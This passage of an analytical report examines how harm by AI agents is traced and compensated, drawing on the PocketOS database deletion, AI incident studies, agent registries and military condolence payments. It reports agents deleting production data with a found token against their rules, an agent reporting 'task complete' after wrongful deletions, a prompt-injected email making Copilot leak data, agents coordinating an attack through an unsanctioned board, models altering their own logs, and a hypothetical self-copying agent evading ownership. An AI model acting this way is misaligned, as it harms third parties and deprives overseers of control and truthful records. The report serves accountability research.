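The clinic can document its own loss, but it also has to show what deleted its appointments. The company that hosts the booking system probably has a log of the billing firm's access key being used to delete them. That would lead the clinic to the firm, but it might not prove that an agent was involved, because a person could have used the same key.

The firm would next look for the agent instance, the running copy that did the job. This is easy if both companies' logs contain the same session identifier, but much harder when agents work together. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, METR found that about 700 agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, and that more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. One agent's log could show that it used a password but not which other agent had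 found it.

Investigators also need the agent's instructions and its permissions. They should keep these separate, because the clinic's claim of carelessness depends largely on the difference between what the agent was told to do and what its permissions let it do.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers should also keep, by default, everything that went into and came out of the agent, including prompts, web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions. They should record whose credentials the agent used and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. For the clinic, that would include what was in the diary before the deletion. Recording the exact model version lets investigators group incidents from the same system or run the agent again.

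These details help separate causes that different companies would have to fix. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into how the system was built, the context in which it worked, and visible errors in how it handled the task. In the clinic example, the missing confirmation step is a system cause, the over-broad key is a contextual cause, and confusing the clinic's records with the customer's is a task error. Public accounts rarely include enough detail for this kind of analysis. When researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data, the published advisories left out the logs and reasoning. Outsiders could not tell whether the agent had mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's requests or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

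*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and points out that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

The table applies these links to the clinic. Only the 30-day figure comes from a company's published policy, and the other entries are what one would usually expect.

| What has to be shown | Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
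|---|---|---|---|
| The loss | Invoices, takings, booking confirmations | Clinic and patients | As long as they choose |
| The action | Log of requests to the booking system | Hosting company | Depends on the hosting company |
| The agent instance | Session identifier and action log | Billing firm or its software supplier | Depends on the billing firm |
| The deployer's account | Customer and payment records | Hosting company and developer | Probably at least while the account is open |
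| Instructions and permissions | Prompts and access key settings | Billing firm, with the developer holding a copy of the prompts | 30 days by default for the developer's copy, if the developer is Anthropic |
| The model version | Version number and list of changes | Developer | Depends on the developer |

### How long the evidence lasts

In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic would probably not have flagged a clean-up job that ended with the message "task complete" as a violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements not to store this data unless the law required it.

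Thirty days is a short time to keep records when the victim does not know that an agent was involved. Suppose the clinic blames the empty diary on a disk failure for three weeks. It asks the hosting company for its logs on day 21 and learns the billing firm's name on day 28. If the firm takes another week to contact the developer, the developer will have deleted its copy five days earlier. The patient who was treated too late might not ask what happened until months later.

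Keeping everything for years would solve this problem, but an agent's logs can contain medical details, private messages and passwords. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs them. They would also allow longer storage where agents handle money or use people's accounts. As a compromise that goes slightly further, the deployer could keep a short receipt of every bulk deletion for several years, with the time, session, access key and number of records deleted, and discard the full prompts much sooner. The deployer should store the receipts where the agent cannot change them, because OpenAI's models have sometimes tried to alter their own logs.

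### What the PocketOS records showed

PocketOS had much better evidence than the clinic would have, because it had deployed the agent itself. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of its system used for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data. He could publish the exact command the agent sent, including the volume's number.

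Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. In what he calls a confession, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model writes such an answer after the event and it may not match whatever led to the deletion. Ezell and colleagues give a similar warning about the reasoning that models write while they work. The rules the agent quoted are more useful, since Crane could compare them with Cursor's documentation and his own project settings.

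Railway's records pointed to the same command but could not have identified an agent on their own. Railway's system treated the request like one from any other authenticated program, as Abdelwahab explains for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The evidence established what had happened but not who was to blame. Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its advertised safeguards, and considered Railway's failures arguably worse. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, in a statement quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Many people online blamed Crane himself, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026).

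Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by action, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. A saved copy of the screen on which Crane created his token would help establish how much of the mistake was his.

Tracing harm also requires a record of both the agent's instructions and its permissions. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September 2026 that when companies had claimed that an AI system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. Brinsa (2026), who reports the remark in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, notes that PocketOS doesn't fit this pattern. Its agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had been given. An investigator with only a log of the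 instructions would see the agent as the whole problem, and one with only a log of the permissions would see nothing wrong.

### What PocketOS recovered, and who bore the loss

At first PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup. Railway had newer disaster backups off-site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Cooper said that once he got in touch with Crane that weekend, his team restored the data within 30 minutes. Railway also changed the command so customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours.

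Another Railway customer seems to have been less fortunate. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, this customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed automatically without mentioning a recovery. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Railway may have had technical reasons for answering the two customers differently, but the publicity very likely made a difference.

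The rental firms and their customers bore much of the immediate loss. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Recovering the database did not make up for those hours, and neither Crane nor Railway mentioned compensation for the rental firms. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

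Public records captured little of this. The AI Incident Database's page on Jer Crane correctly lists him as the deployer but leaves out that he was also a victim. To be useful, a record also has to be updated when the facts change. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes "significant data loss", which was how things looked before Railway restored the data.

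### Whether agents can repair the harm themselves

People at Railway repaired the damage in this case. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could repair damage.

To learn what people want from a repair, the researchers first asked twenty people with programming skills to compare pairs of recovery plans and explain their choices. The researchers used the answers to draw up eight criteria, including speed, likelihood of success, side effects, communication and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then compared 1,130 pairs of plans. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. But when two people rated the same pair, their agreement was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

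The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on virtual desktop computers where an agent had already caused harm. In one, it had posted a file of sensitive employee information to a public channel at work. The agent had either 15 or 50 steps to put things right. The researchers compared three versions of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- The first version worked without extra help.
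- The second generated ten plans, and another model used the eight criteria to choose one.
- The third also generated ten plans, but a small model trained on the 1,130 human comparisons chose among them.

Human judges compared complete repairs without a fixed pass mark. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, the version with the trained model scored 120 points above the unaided agent, and the version with the written criteria scored 75 points above. These gaps imply that judges would prefer the trained version to the unaided agent about 67 percent of the time, and the criteria version about 61 percent. The advantage was greatest when the agent had only 15 steps.

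These are decent improvements for a fairly simple method, but they do not show how often a repair fully worked, since the better of two repairs can still be bad. The judges were also not the people harmed. Deleting the misplaced file, for example, does not help an employee whose colleagues have already read it. And the experiment covered only harm that somebody had already noticed, whereas the clinic's main problem is that the agent reported success.

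*AIR* (2026) tests detection as well as repair, using a coding agent, a computer-use agent and an embodied agent, which acts through a physical or simulated body. It also measures whether the system can write a rule that prevents the incident from recurring. Its results were robust for the coding agent, but the researchers did not score repair for some incidents because the harm was irreversible.

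Automatic repair could also destroy evidence. An agent that wipes an infected computer and reinstalls its software may fix the problem but erase the only record of how it began. The billing firm should copy the logs before giving any agent access to the damaged system. It should probably also use a different agent for the repair, because Abdelwahab warns that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse.

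### Agent identifiers and registries

The clinic would have found the billing firm much sooner if the agent had presented a name that the hosting company could log. The Agent Name Service, a proposed standard for such names, became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026 with the support of eleven organisations. Its specifications are still drafts.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard under which a company would register an agent under an internet domain and prove that it controls the domain. The company would then receive a digital certificate for that version of the agent, and would have to register again whenever the software changed. Each registration would go into a public log that nobody could alter afterwards. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem*, adds that businesses could check whether an agent had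 changed owners. Sine is not a neutral source, because Sine works for GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard.

The log would prove who controlled a domain on a given day and which version they had declared, but not that the agent behaved well or who wrote its software. A legal identifier for the registrant's organisation is optional, so a name might lead only to an obscure domain. Copies of one version would presumably share a name, so investigators would still need session identifiers to tell them apart. The name would have helped the clinic only if the hosting company had refused to deal with unnamed agents.

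The permanent log also reduces privacy, although the loss is limited because the log records registrations and not an agent's individual actions. Anyone can read it, and a person who runs an agent under a personal domain could never remove the history of when they registered, updated or retired it. That seems reasonable for a business whose agents can delete other people's records, but less so for somebody whose agent only sorts their own email. A fairer design might hide the names of private individuals unless a court or regulator asked for them.

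Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create an official registry of providers whose agents act for individuals on large online platforms. Warner released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, and it is now before a Senate committee. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the registry as a way to establish human ownership. Under the *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft*, providers could register by declaring that they met the requirements, and the FTC or a certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days.

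The registry would tell a platform which company provides an agent, but it would be less help to a stranger the agent harms. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office, agents must record their actions in real time and give the records to their user, unless the user has told them to delete them. That protects the user's privacy, but it could also let a user erase a victim's best evidence. Under the bill, users, agent providers and platforms could complain to the FTC, but the summary does not mention anyone else. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also leaves open who pays when an agent acts without authorisation. The billing firm's agent works for a business, so the bill would probably not cover it.

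### Agents without a known owner

Someone who uses an agent to steal will not enter it in a registry, and a careless user may not bother to. Investigators may still be able to find these owners through payments to the hosting company or the model's developer.

Lopez describes a harder case, in which an agent moves money into a digital wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. If it then harms somebody, there may be no owner to sue. Lopez says that no one has documented such an agent but that no current technology would prevent one. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the agents belonged to OpenAI and California knew whom to sue.

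Good records could still help the victim of an ownerless agent. The server company could shut the agent down, and the victim could use a log from the damaged system to prove that an agent caused the loss. A court might hold the person who first launched the agent responsible, if anyone could trace it to them. Otherwise nobody would apologise or pay damages, and a common fund would be the only realistic source of compensation.

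### An incident record for the clinic

The record below is invented. It includes much of what Ezell and colleagues recommend, but they focus mainly on causes, so the record also covers the loss, the response and the accounts of the people affected. The billing firm would keep it and give the clinic a copy.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Opened 2 December 2026, updated 4 December, still open | Billing firm |
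| The clinic's own account | "We opened on Monday and the diary was blank. For three weeks we thought it was the disk." | Receptionist, unedited |
| The patient's own account | "My scan was on the 10th, but they had no record of me. I finally had it on the 27th. I want to know if waiting made it worse." | Patient, unedited, with consent |
| Action | Deletion of all future appointments, Saturday 7 November, 23:42 | Hosting company's log |
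| Agent instance | Session 8841, which ended at 23:47 with the message "task complete" | Billing firm's action log |
| Deployer | Billing firm, identified by its access key | Hosting company's account records |
| Instruction | "Remove old records from this customer's account" | Stored prompt |
| Permissions | Deletion in every account on the booking system, though the task needed only one | Key settings |
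| Model | Exact version number; no confirmation step before bulk deletion | Developer |
| Other causes checked | No sign of disk failure or staff error | Hosting company and clinic |
| Conclusion | The agent deleted the appointments | Reviewer who had not set up the agent |
| Loss | $40,000 for recovery, $25,000 in income, 300 missed appointments, one delayed treatment under medical review | Invoices, takings, restored diary |
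| Response | Acknowledged on 3 December; $40,000 paid on 4 December; the clinic keeps its right to sue | Letter and bank record |
| Evidence | Developer's copy of the prompts saved on 3 December, four days before its deletion date | Billing firm and developer |
| Corrections | The clinic and the patient can add to this record through a named contact | Billing firm |

The firm could reply to the two personal accounts but should not be able to edit them, even where it disagrees. It should leave the patient's account out of any public version. If the full record lacked that account, the firm might count the patient's case as just one of 300 missed appointments, because nothing in the agent's log would show that the 17-day delay mattered.

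## What payment and apology do for the people harmed

In the invented record, the billing firm pays the clinic $40,000 the day after it acknowledges the deletion. Supporters of amends think a response like this gives people what they need without a long argument about fault. Critics think it lets those who cause serious harm settle the matter cheaply. Armed forces have made thousands of such payments, and the amounts mostly support the critics' view. The people who received these payments, or waited for them, have complained about getting money with no explanation or an apology but no payment, though they have seldom objected to amends as such.

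### What armed forces have paid

The $2,500 per death that the American military offered at Haditha was about the usual condolence payment in Iraq. Wexler and Robbennolt report that the military paid about $4,200 per death in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2003 and 2006 under the Foreign Claims Act, which covers carelessness outside combat and allows up to $100,000. A family that showed American soldiers had been careless might therefore receive only about $1,700 more than a family whose relative had died in a lawful airstrike.

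British forces paid similar sums in Afghanistan. Britain paid £688,000 for 289 civilian deaths between 2006 and 2013, an average of £2,380 each, according to an analysis by the charity Action on Armed Violence reported in Forces News' *Afghanistan*. Some families received less. After a helicopter strike killed a husband, two sons and two daughters, Britain paid $10,200, or $2,040 per death, according to Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *UK compensation bill for civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan reaches £32m* (2021).

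Ceasefire's total for the two wars is £31.8 million over 6,633 cases, an average of about £4,800 a case. The average was about £1,100 in Afghanistan and about £13,900 in Iraq. Much of the difference comes from larger payments to people who sued. ITV News' *Ministry of Defence paid nearly £22 million in Iraq War compensation claims* (2017) reports that a British claims officer in Iraq settled 1,145 cases for £2.1 million, or about £1,800 each. The Ministry of Defence settled another 326 cases out of court for £19.8 million, or about £60,700 each.

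The $61.8 million settlement for Iran Air Flight 655 was larger still. It averaged about $213,000 per person if it covered all 290 people on board, or about $247,000 if it covered only 250. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the total would be worth about $127 million today.

One of the two hostages killed in the 2015 drone strike in Pakistan was Giovanni Lo Porto, an aid worker from Italy. His family received $1.2 million from the United States, according to The American Prospect (2022). This was the largest American payment for a single death in these accounts.

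| Payment | Average or amount | Who dealt with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| US condolence payment at Haditha | $2,500 per death | The American military |
| US Foreign Claims Act, Iraq and Afghanistan | About $4,200 per death | The American military |
| UK payments in Afghanistan | £2,380 per death | British claims staff |
| UK claims settled in Iraq | About £1,800 per case, including property damage | British claims staff |
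| UK out-of-court settlements, Iraq | About £60,700 per case | The ministry, facing a lawsuit |
| Iran Air Flight 655 | About $213,000 per death, if it covered everyone | Two governments, during a case at the International Court of Justice |
| Giovanni Lo Porto | $1.2 million for one death | The American government, after a public apology by the president |

### Why the amounts differ so much

The harm differed across these cases. The 326 British settlements came from about 1,200 claims of wrongful imprisonment or mistreatment, which are more serious accusations than an honest mistake in combat. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights also lists a £2.83 million award that Britain paid to nine Iraqis and the relatives of a tenth, Baha Mousa, over torture and breaches of the right to life. The claims officer in Iraq, by contrast, also handled property damage, and small property claims lower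 the average.

This explains only some of the gap. The average out-of-court settlement was about 25 times the average payment for a death in Afghanistan, and it is hard to believe that wrongful imprisonment usually does 25 times as much harm as killing someone. The former detainees could bring a case in a British court, while most bereaved Afghan families dealt only with a claims office.

Suing was risky, since the ministry had settled only 326 of the 1,200 claims by 2017. But £19.8 million divided among all 1,200 claims is still £16,500 each, about nine times the average payment by the claims officer in Iraq. The ministry later settled over 400 more cases of detention and mistreatment, which probably lowered the average. In an answer to Parliament published by Parallel Parliament, it reported paying £27.3 million on 755 claims for death or injury brought in Britain, or about £36,000 each.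 Its ex gratia payments through the claims offices averaged less than £1,500.

These figures are the best evidence that amends can be a cheap substitute for compensation. The Foreign Claims Act payments suggest that a finding of fault doesn't raise payments much either, as long as the armed force that did the harm also decides how much to pay for it. A court, a government or a great deal of publicity seems to have raised the sums.

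Supporters of small payments can argue that no sum measures a life and that payments should fit local custom. American claims officers in Somalia capped death claims at $10,000 to match local custom, though they mostly paid between $3,000 and $5,000. In Haiti, they found the local method of calculating damages too confusing and allowed between $5,000 and $14,000. Considering local prices and customs is reasonable, but the officers were interpreting those customs on behalf of the side that had to pay.

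Symbolic payments for deaths can also look insulting next to payments for property, which can be based on the cost of repairs. Simmons warns that people will see a scheme as unjust if it pays less for a death than for a damaged vehicle. In Afghanistan, the British claims office paid as little as $50 for a death or injury and as much as $232,400 for property damage. At the exchange rates of the time, the larger sum was roughly 60 times the average British payment for a death. The property owner may well have lost that much, but a bereaved family who heard about the payment would find the difference hard to accept.

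Payments also depended on who had died. Lo Porto's family received 480 times the sum offered for each death at Haditha, and The American Prospect writes that families of Afghan and Pakistani drone victims never received similar payments. Some Yemeni families received more than most. After a strike on a wedding party killed 12 people, members of the party received $750,000 and 105 rifles through the local authorities. Wexler and Robbennolt note that some observers suspect the United States supplied the money, but the United States had not acknowledged any role.

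### An apology without payment in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that has pressed the survivors' case, the US government repeated for a week that the strike had hit a terrorist. News footage then contradicted that account.

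On 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, offered his "sincere and profound condolences" at a news conference. He was considering an ex gratia payment but suggested that people in Afghanistan were difficult to reach now that American troops had left (Los Angeles Times, *An errant U.S. drone strike killed 10 members of their family*, 2021), although reporters reached the family the next day.

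Emal Ahmadi, whose three-year-old daughter Malika died in a US drone strike, told the Associated Press that an apology was not enough (*Afghan survivors of US drone strike*, 2021). He asked the United States to find and punish whoever was responsible, pay compensation and help several relatives move to another country. The family has since received only part of what he asked for.

- **Punishment:** In December 2021, the survivors learned that the troops involved would face no disciplinary action. They were frustrated and saddened, according to Gannon (2021), in *Afghan victims saddened US drone strike to go unpunished*.
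- **Apology:** In January 2022, Emal Ahmadi told The American Prospect that nobody had apologised to the family personally. Parts of the house were still in ruins.
- **Relocation:** Several relatives reached the United States, but this took more than a year. Washington Examiner's *US gives no answer on relocations, compensation for drone strike victims’ family* (2024) found that the government had still not kept all of its promises by February 2024.
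- **Payment:** Pentagon officials discussed amends with Ahmadi's employer in October 2021, according to the ACLU's *Food Aid Organization Asks Pentagon to Help Family Members, Staff, and Survivors* (2021). Nineteen months later, some survivors were struggling in California while they waited for the money, as described in The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023).

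Drop Site News' *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S.* seems to be the latest public account of the payment. When it was published, the family had still received nothing and was living partly on food stamps. Their lawyers described their talks with the government as constructive and confidential, and the Pentagon told the outlet that it "continues to take steps to respond".

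The case is awkward for supporters of amends, who expect payment to come quickly when nobody has to argue about fault. The United States had admitted the essential facts within three weeks, and the promised payment was explicitly not an admission of fault. Something other than blame must have delayed the payment, perhaps disagreement about the amount.

The Netherlands offered victims both an apology and compensation, but took about ten years to do so. Thompson and colleagues report that in 2026 the Dutch defence ministry disclosed that, after an internal investigation, it had offered both to victims of a Dutch airstrike on a university building in Mosul. They do not say how much the ministry offered, but the offer covered both things the Ahmadi family was waiting for. The ministry has also announced reforms that include direct apologies and new ways for civilians to report harm.

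A formal compensation scheme does not guarantee quick payment. More than 100 Afghans had applied to Australia's scheme for war victims by October 2026, and Australia had not yet paid any of them, according to *Australia Has Yet to Pay Afghan War Victims Compensation* (Rahmati, 2026).

### Money without an explanation

Unlike the Ahmadi family, Faisal bin Ali Jaber received money without an apology. After a drone strike in Yemen killed two of his relatives, he was given $100,000 in cash, or $50,000 for each death, which was 20 times the Haditha payment. The money came in secret, with no paperwork or explanation, and he said the United States seemed to think it could "silence the families of the victims with money". The secrecy probably made him more suspicious, and despite the payment he went to court to ask for a declaration that the strike was unlawful.

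Other people have asked for more than money. An Afghan man whose community lost 47 people in an airstrike in July 2008 compared the lack of acknowledgement or apology to salt in a wound. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, President Obama apologised and his administration offered compensation, but the president of Médecins Sans Frontières still demanded an independent investigation because she did not know why the attack had happened. One family turned down the American fund for victims of the September 11 attacks because they wanted a trial to hold people accountable.

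American forces in South Korea have responded more fully to harm they caused. In 2002 an American military vehicle killed two schoolgirls during a training exercise, and the military's slow apology contributed to huge protests. The military then adopted a policy of apologising first and working out the details later. Soldiers from the division responsible went back each year to help the girls' families with their planting. When a stray training shell later damaged a house, a two-star general visited the village, the army paid the owner on the spot, and South Korean soldiers repaired the roof. Responding well to a damaged roof in a friendly country is much easier than responding well to a death in a war, but the clinic's case is more like the damaged roof.

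These examples come mostly from people who spoke to reporters or went to court, so they probably over-represent dissatisfied people. A family that accepted a payment and wanted to be left alone would not appear in them.

### What the research found

Controlled studies are less vulnerable to this problem, though few of them concern war. Wexler and Robbennolt's review finds that people respond best to an apology that accepts responsibility for the harm. Expressing sympathy without accepting responsibility can also help, but less. Amends are more effective when they include an offer to repair the damage, partly because people may take the offer as a sign of remorse. Apologies also tend to reassure people that the harm won't happen again, even when they don't promise this.

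Wexler and Robbennolt are unsure whether the findings on repair extend to condolence payments, which are small compared with the loss. Their doubt is sensible because an offer to mend a broken object is quite different from $2,500 for a dead relative. The findings may apply better to the clinic because the billing firm could offer to pay the whole recovery bill.

A Dutch study examined whether modest payments can have symbolic value on their own by asking people about a proposed law that would give relatives a fixed sum when an accident or crime killed or badly injured someone. The law did not require an apology, and it described the payment as different from real compensation. People who might qualify still saw the payment as an acknowledgment of responsibility and a sign of fair treatment. The more they blamed the person who caused the harm, the more they thought such a payment was needed.

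Under the Dutch proposal, an insurer or a public fund would usually have supplied the money. This is mildly encouraging for a common fund for agents, since it suggests that a payment can serve as some acknowledgement even if the wrongdoer does not fund it. But the proposal treated the wrongdoer as the one who owed the money, and a fund that paid the clinic without mentioning the billing firm might not have the same effect.

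### Whether payments helped the people who made them

Silverman's *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020) examined 4,046 condolence payments that coalition forces made in Iraq between 2004 and 2008. Silverman matched them with records of civilian harm and insurgent attacks, and found that compensation reduced local violence, whether people received cash or help in kind. He thinks the payments gave civilians new information about the coalition's intentions. A family that receives compensation has some reason to believe the harm was a mistake.

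*Restitution or Retribution* found a similar pattern in payments to Iraqis whom the coalition had detained and later released as innocent. Violence fell most in Sunni and mixed areas, and for the kinds of attack that civilians were most likely to inform on.

The results could be skewed if officers were able to hand out money more easily in places that were already becoming safer. The detainee study tries to address this by using differences in payments that were plausibly unrelated to local violence. The two studies have similar findings, which is fairly good evidence that compensation served the coalition's military aims. They are much weaker evidence that it helped the families, because both measured attacks and not how the recipients fared.

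These results may partly support the critics. If $2,500 is enough to reduce attacks, a force that pays for that reason has no need to pay more. A company could reason the same way if a small early payment reduced lawsuits and bad publicity.

### How often AI incidents lead to payment

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a comparable record for AI. It covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, the public repository of AI incidents. Three researchers read the summaries and picked out 671 incidents in which somebody had taken substantial action, such as issuing a refund or redesigning a product. They drew up a list of ten kinds of response from a random 200 of these. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then read the summaries and linked news articles for all 1,060 incidents and recorded which responses had occurred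 and who had made them.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% |
| Attribution, meaning an investigation or lawsuit | 47% |
| Reform | 28% |
| Remedy | 15% |
| Compensation, a part of remedy | 6% |

The figure for acknowledgement includes public protests and any statement by the party responsible, even a denial. For example, it counts Tesla's response to a lawsuit over a crash, which was to publish vehicle logs suggesting the driver was at fault. The figure for remedy includes fines and criminal charges as well as help for victims. Compensation, the most relevant category for somebody who has lost money, appears in only 65 incidents.

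Xiao and colleagues compared the model's work with human coding of 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of response. The model was right about the response 87 percent of the time and about who had made it 79 percent of the time. Such errors matter most for rare responses. If the model had wrongly reported compensation in 2 percent of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 cases it reported would be false. It could also have missed some cases, but even if it had overlooked compensation in 13 percent of all incidents, the true share would be only about 19 percent, still much lower than the share for public statements.

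The repository relies mainly on press reports, so it probably omits confidential settlements. Some victims may also have received money after the study ended, because few of the 176 incidents that led to legal action had been resolved by then.

AI companies provided the compensation in 53 of the 65 incidents, but they made public statements in 489 incidents. Most of the payments the study describes followed a lawsuit or other legal pressure. DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices, and a background-check company and its subsidiary paid $10.5 million after producing inaccurate reports.

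People who were harmed without using the system had very little influence. They took legal action in 27 incidents and hardly appear elsewhere in the study. A court ordered Google to pay €3,800 to one of them, an entrepreneur in Milan whose reputation had suffered because of Google's autocomplete suggestions. The entrepreneur knew which company to sue, but the clinic would not.

Few of these incidents are likely to involve agents. Agents that could act on other people's systems were still uncommon in 2024, and the study's examples mostly concern facial recognition, fake images, chatbots and driver assistance. The 6 percent is therefore a rough baseline for AI in general.

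After the Hugging Face and PocketOS incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Railway gave technical help but did not mention compensation in their public statements. They may have paid people privately. If so, other victims cannot use those payments to judge whether an offer is fair.

### What the clinic and its patients would receive

A flat scale pays a fixed sum for each kind of harm, roughly as condolence payments do. Full compensation is meant to cover the actual loss. The table compares the two for the clinic example, using an invented scale of $2,500 for a business that loses its records, $2,500 for a serious injury and $50 for a missed appointment. In the example, the patient who was treated too late could prove losses of $150,000 (also an invented figure), with $50,000 for treatment and lost earnings and $100,000 for pain and suffering.

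| Loss | Flat scale | Full compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's recovery costs and lost income | $2,500 | $65,000 |
| 300 missed appointments | $15,000 | $24,000, at $80 each in lost wages |
| Patient treated too late | $2,500 | $150,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $239,000 |

The flat scale works fairly well for the missed appointments. Each patient gets $50 of the $80 they lost, and many would prefer that to filling in forms and finding a payslip to get another $30. The clinic, however, gets less than 4 percent of its loss, and since it can easily document that loss, there is no good reason to offer it a symbolic sum.

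The patient who was treated too late would do worst, receiving less than 2 percent of full compensation. Even if the patient had only a 40 percent chance of proving that the delay caused the harm, and a lawyer would keep a third of any award, the claim would be worth $40,000 on average, 16 times the flat payment of $2,500. A patient who needs money for treatment this month might nevertheless accept the payment and sign away the right to sue. This is the clearest way amends could buy off a claim cheaply, and the firm can avoid it by making the payment without asking for anything in return.

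The billing firm could combine the two approaches by paying the clinic's $65,000 in full, giving each of the 300 patients a flat $80 without asking for proof, and paying the injured patient $2,500 at once for immediate costs. That would come to $91,500, with the rest of the injured patient's claim still open.

If the firm apologized only for "any inconvenience", it would express sympathy without accepting responsibility, which the research suggests is less effective. It should say that its agent deleted the appointments, that it had given the agent too much access, and that it has since restricted the access key. In the invented record, the injured patient also asks whether waiting for the scan made the illness worse. The patient would not learn this from a payment of either $2,500 or $150,000, so the firm should pay for an independent medical review and let the patient see the result, even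 if it makes the claim more expensive.

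## Whether redress lasts when it depends on goodwill

Supporters of amends mostly rely on an organisation's own policy, which new leaders can drop, while supporters of liability or mandatory reporting would impose duties from outside. The American military's system for addressing civilian harm is a good test, because it rested partly on policy and partly on law when leaders who disliked it took over in January 2025. The parts that the law required have survived, though some exist in little more than name, and much of what depended on policy has stopped. Payments to victims had hardly begun even under leaders who supported them.

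### How the American system came apart

Hunke, Shiel and Voss (2024), in *Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)*, found that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the 166 new posts in its 2022 plan by November 2024. The department's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), judged that six or seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 (its report gives both figures). But the department had fully met none of them by the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025.

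That is a strict measure, since an objective counted as complete only if every office involved had finished every action under it. More importantly, by July 2025 the inspectors rated all 11 objectives "at risk" because some of the offices responsible had stopped work.

Some of the problems began before the new leadership took over. Fourteen parts of the department had struggled to hire and train people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff disputes much of this criticism but, according to the inspectors, offered no new evidence.

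In February 2025, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence or cutting it heavily. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the 2023 Instruction. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices acted as if he had. The Army stopped all its work on civilian harm. One command had largely given up its staff and duties in this area by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. A policy can therefore collapse without being cancelled, because people stop committing staff and resources to it once they expect it to end.

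The Center shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). It has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's harm assessments until the department pushed him out, told Turse that its leaders kept the Center going mostly so they could say they were following the law. Bryant is hardly neutral, but the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 also all wanted to keep the programme, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

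The department also lost its planned database of civilian harm. It would have held records of assessments, investigations and condolence payments in one place, making it easier to compare cases, which the military had seldom done. The Army had planned to start using it on 1 October 2025, but testers found it unusable, and the Army stopped funding it before delivery.

### Money that commanders did not have to spend

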